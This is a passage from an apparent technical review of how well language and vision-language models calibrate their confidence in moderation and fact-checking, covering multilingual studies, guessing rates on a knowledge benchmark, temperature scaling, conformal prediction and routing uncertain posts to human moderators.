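A correct verdict with entropy below 0.1 receives up to 0.2 in extra reward. A wrong verdict receives a penalty of 0.05 if its entropy is below 0.1, and a reward of 0.2 if its entropy is above 0.5. Mei and colleagues intended this scheme to make the model confident only when it is likely to be right.

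The numbers provide a weaker incentive than that. Let $p$ be the chance that a verdict is right. High confidence earns $0.2p - 0.05(1-p)$ on average, and low confidence earns $0.2(1-p)$, so high confidence earns more whenever $p$ exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. The model therefore does better on average by expressing near certainty about a meme even when it has a 40% chance of being wrong.

On Hateful Memes, the 7B model's average entropy after ExPO-HM was 0.019 when it was right and 0.048 when it was wrong. With two possible answers, an entropy of 0.048 means the model gave its chosen answer a probability above 99%. ExPO-HM did make the model less certain when it was wrong than when it was right, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had left it slightly more certain when wrong (0.226) than when right (0.278). But a moderator who reviewed only verdicts with a probability below 0.95 would probably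 still see few of the mistakes. The fall in expected calibration error (ECE) seems to come mostly from the model being right more often.

*VL-Calibration* (2026), which trains Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B (2025) to report their confidence more accurately, includes a manual review of 1,000 answers. Most of the high-confidence errors came from visual hallucination, in which the model answered as if the picture contained something it did not, and others came from flawed reasoning. The review counted any confidence above 0.40 as high, so these errors include many answers that a moderation system would have sent to a person.

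### Fact-checking in 47 languages

The largest study of confidence across languages and regions is text-only. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, which 174 fact-checking organisations had rated true or false between 2009 and 2023. The models were Llama 2 in three sizes, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The last two were released in 2024 and the rest by 2023. None could search the web. Three of the four prompts imitated an ordinary user, for example by adding "Is this true?" in the claim's language. The fourth, in English, told the model to act as a professional fact-checker.

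Two people sorted each answer to the user prompts into "true", "false" or "other". "Other" included refusals and any hedge, such as "probably". Qazi and colleagues then computed two figures:

$$\text{certainty rate} = \frac{\text{definite verdicts}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct definite verdicts}}{\text{definite verdicts}}$$

Small models gave definite verdicts more often, and more of those verdicts were wrong. Llama 2 7B gave definite verdicts on up to 88% of claims, and around 60% of its definite verdicts were correct. GPT-4o was correct in up to 89% of its definite verdicts, but could give them on fewer than 40% of claims. On Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave a definite verdict 27% of the time and was right in 81% of those cases, while Llama 2 7B gave one 82% of the time and was right in 63%. At those rates, GPT-4 would give about 219 correct and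 51 wrong verdicts on 1,000 Portuguese claims, while Llama 2 7B would give about 517 correct and 303 wrong, or about six times as many wrong verdicts as GPT-4.

Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability and more competent people underestimate theirs. The data do not fully support the comparison. A certainty rate is not a probability of being right, so a model is not underestimating its ability just because its certainty rate is 40% and its selective accuracy is 89%. It may have hedged on claims it would have got wrong. o1-preview also breaks the pattern, with a certainty rate of 72% and a selective accuracy of 84%.

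Accuracy was lower in languages other than English, by up to 4.3% for Portuguese and Hindi. Differences between regions were larger. Qazi and colleagues compared 1,000 claims about the Global North with 1,000 about the Global South, each half true and half false. For five of the models, including o1-preview and the three Llamas, selective accuracy was 6% to 12% lower on the claims about the Global South. GPT-4o's was 3.9% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

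The models also hedged more on the Southern claims, which gives some warning of the errors. The certainty rate fell by 22% to 28% for the larger models but by only about 12% for Llama 2 7B and 13B, even though those two were among the models that lost the most accuracy. The warning was therefore weakest in the cheapest models, though o1-preview's certainty rate also fell by only 12%. More hedging would also leave a local fact-checker with more unanswered questions. Because the claims contain no pictures and the models are old, we cannot apply these figures directly to current VLMs.

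*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which is also text-only, measured actual probabilities using multiple-choice questions in many languages. The table gives percentages for four model families available by 2025.

| Model | ECE, high-resource languages | ECE, low-resource languages | AUC, high-resource languages | AUC, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 16.7 | 27.1 | 77.6 | 60.4 |
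| Phi | 24.3 | 30.0 | 63.4 | 50.7 |
| Mistral | 30.1 | 38.8 | 65.6 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek | 17.4 | 36.6 | 58.1 | 57.2 |

Calibration was worse in low-resource languages for all four models. For a review queue, AUC matters more than calibration, because a developer can adjust scores that are uniformly too high, but this doesn't help if the scores fail to rank wrong answers below correct ones. In low-resource languages, Phi's confidence was almost useless for finding its errors. Qwen 2.5's was still somewhat useful, but much less than in high-resource languages.

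### How often current models guess

Evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions in 42 subjects. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The test is made for text models and uses open answers, so a model that does not know can decline. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

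$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer, compared with 92% for its predecessor. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) is right most often, on 79% of the questions. Its net score of 67, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, implies that it is wrong on about 12%, so it guesses on more than half of the 21% it cannot answer.

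LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. So the link between small size and overconfidence that Qazi and colleagues found in older models is not a general rule. How readily a model declines seems to depend largely on how its developer trained it. A platform choosing a model for unfamiliar posts should look at this rate as well as accuracy. But the test contains no images or posts, and a model that declines an obscure legal question may still give a firm verdict on a photograph.

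### How little anyone has measured on unfamiliar posts

Direct measurements of a VLM's calibration on posts from unseen countries or about unseen events are very hard to find. The tests on memes in six languages, unseen video topics and unseen types of disaster report accuracy or F1. Gupta and colleagues examine calibration across disasters, but for classifiers that learn from a few labelled posts about the new disaster. For formats, Jiang and colleagues examine calibration on sketches and paintings, but the task is naming objects. There seems to be no comparable study for regions.

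The nearest substitute for a test on unfamiliar events is one with contradictory inputs. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) started with sets in which a video, a sound and a text all presented the same thing, such as a barking dog. They replaced one, two or all three with material about something else, then asked a question with five options, including abstaining. When all three had been replaced, no two sources agreed, so people judged abstaining to be right in about 98% of cases.

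The test covered ten models, including Gemini 2.5 (2025) and GPT-4o-mini (2024). Their average confidence stayed between roughly 60% and 100% even when all three inputs conflicted. VideoLLaMA2 (2024) and Phi-4 almost never abstained. Asking Gemini 2.0 for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on consistent inputs from 90% to 96%, but lowered its score from 81% to 51% when all three inputs conflicted.

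Replacing the text lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points, compared with 6.1 points for replacing the video. If a model relies this heavily on text, a misleading caption could easily override what a picture shows. However, the conflicts in the test are blatant, and many misleading posts contain no such conflict.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for miscalibration. A developer chooses the temperature $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit labelled posts outside the training data. With $T = 2$ and two labels, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

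With two labels, scaling never changes how the posts rank by confidence, so a threshold of 0.81 after scaling selects exactly the same posts as 0.95 did before. Scaling brings the confidence scores closer to the classifier's actual accuracy, but it cannot help a moderator find errors among the posts the classifier was most confident about.

The temperature also suits only the kind of data it was fitted on. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' tests, it reduced CoOp's ECE from 6.35 to 2.96 on trained classes, but only from 12.45 to 9.45 on new ones. For MaPLe, it slightly reduced ECE on trained classes but raised it from 5.76 to 7.28 on new ones. The smaller differences are unreliable because the published accuracies also change. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, so the scores must come from separate training runs.

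Jiang and colleagues fitted the temperature on ordinary source images and applied it to adapted models. This scaling roughly halved the average calibration error for most of the five methods. But on the paintings and cartoons, where TDA was already well calibrated, it raised TDA's expected calibration error from 1.50 to 10.95.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee, though not about a single verdict. It returns a set of labels, and the guarantee concerns how often the set includes the correct one. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues apply it to CLIP. In its simplest form it works as follows:

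1. Collect $N$ labelled posts that played no part in training, and choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, such as 10%.
2. For each post, compute $s_i = 1 - \hat p(y_i)$, where $\hat p(y_i)$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A high $s_i$ means that the classifier did badly.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $\hat s$.
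4. For a new post, return the set $C(x)$ of all labels whose score $1 - \hat p(y)$ is at most $\hat s$.

With 99 posts and $\alpha = 0.10$, $\hat s$ is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.70. Any label with a probability of at least 0.30 then enters the set. A post with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 gets one label, and the system can act on it. A post with 0.60 and 0.40 gets both, and goes to a moderator. The guarantee is

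$$P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds because, if the new post comes from the same pool as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions. The chance that it falls within the first 90 is therefore at least 90%. The classifier doesn't have to be good or well calibrated for this to hold, but a bad one produces more sets with both labels.

The argument requires that the calibration posts and the new posts be exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order. A new country or event breaks this condition. Suppose the logo classifier, which is always 90% confident, is calibrated on 999 political videos with $\alpha = 0.20$. It is right on about 90% of them, so the 800th smallest score is 0.10, and each set contains only the label with probability 0.90. On political videos, the sets contain the correct label 90% of the time, which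 is better than the promised 80%. On health advertising, they contain it 50% of the time, but every set still has just one label, so the size of the sets doesn't reveal the problem.

Even without any shift, the guarantee has two further limits. First, it is an average over all posts. If 90% of posts are in English and their sets contain the correct label 98% of the time, the average is still 95% when the sets for the remaining posts contain it only 68% of the time. Second, the guarantee does not apply separately to the posts that the system handles automatically. If 600 of 1,000 sets contain both labels and 50 sets miss the correct one, all 50 errors are among the 400 posts handled automatically, an error rate of 12.5% instead of 5%.

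Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that CLIP's unknown training data do not invalidate the guarantee, because only the calibration and test posts need to match. The mismatch with the training data does make the sets larger and less useful. Their method, Conf-OT, reduces the size of the sets by up to 20% by adjusting CLIP's scores on the calibration and test images together, without using the labels of individual images. Tuning CLIP on the labelled calibration images would break the guarantee, since the model would then do better on them than on new ones. But Conf-OT assumes that each label is as common in the test images as in the calibration images. That assumption would fail for a disaster like the Sri Lanka floods, which had an unusually high share of uninformative tweets.

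### Sending doubtful posts to people

Letting a model abstain helps only if it abstains on cases it would get wrong. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 (2026) on 95 written claims. One version could search the web, run code and answer "uncertain". It answered "uncertain" on 6 claims and was right on 87 of the other 89. Another version could search but always had to answer, and it was right on 93 of the 95. The option to abstain therefore left six claims unanswered and did not reduce the number of errors. The test was small and easy, since GPT-5.4 was right on 97% of the claims even without search, and it provides little evidence about unfamiliar pictures.

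A hypothetical platform receives 10,000 posts a day, acts automatically on the classifier's verdicts when confidence is at least 0.90, and sends the rest to moderators. The classifier is right 91.6% of the time on familiar posts. When a new event fills the platform with unfamiliar pictures, accuracy falls to 81%. The table compares two ways this can happen.

| | Posts sent to moderators | Errors among them | Errors that nobody sees |
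|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar posts | 2,000 | 600 | 240 |
| New event, confidence falls | 5,000 | 1,750 | 150 |
| New event, confidence stays high | 2,000 | 600 | 1,300 |

If confidence falls, the review queue grows to 5,000 posts, two and a half times its usual length. The longer queue clearly warns the platform of a problem, but fewer errors slip through than before only if there are enough moderators to check it. If they can check only 2,000 posts, the operator may lower the confidence threshold and let the 3,000 highest-confidence posts in the queue pass unchecked. If a quarter of those are misclassified, the number of unseen errors rises from 150 to 900.

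If confidence stays high, the queue has the same length and the same share of errors as it did the day before, even though the number of unseen errors has more than quintupled.

Even a small random audit of the automatic decisions would reveal the difference. In a sample of 100, the platform would expect about 3 errors on a normal day and about 16 during the event. To find which posts are affected, it would have to sample each language, country or event separately, because a sharp drop in accuracy in a language with few posts barely changes the overall error rate.

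The audit also needs correct labels, which may not exist in the first hours of an event. Until someone confirms where and when a picture was taken, the platform can only hold the post back or mark it as unverified.
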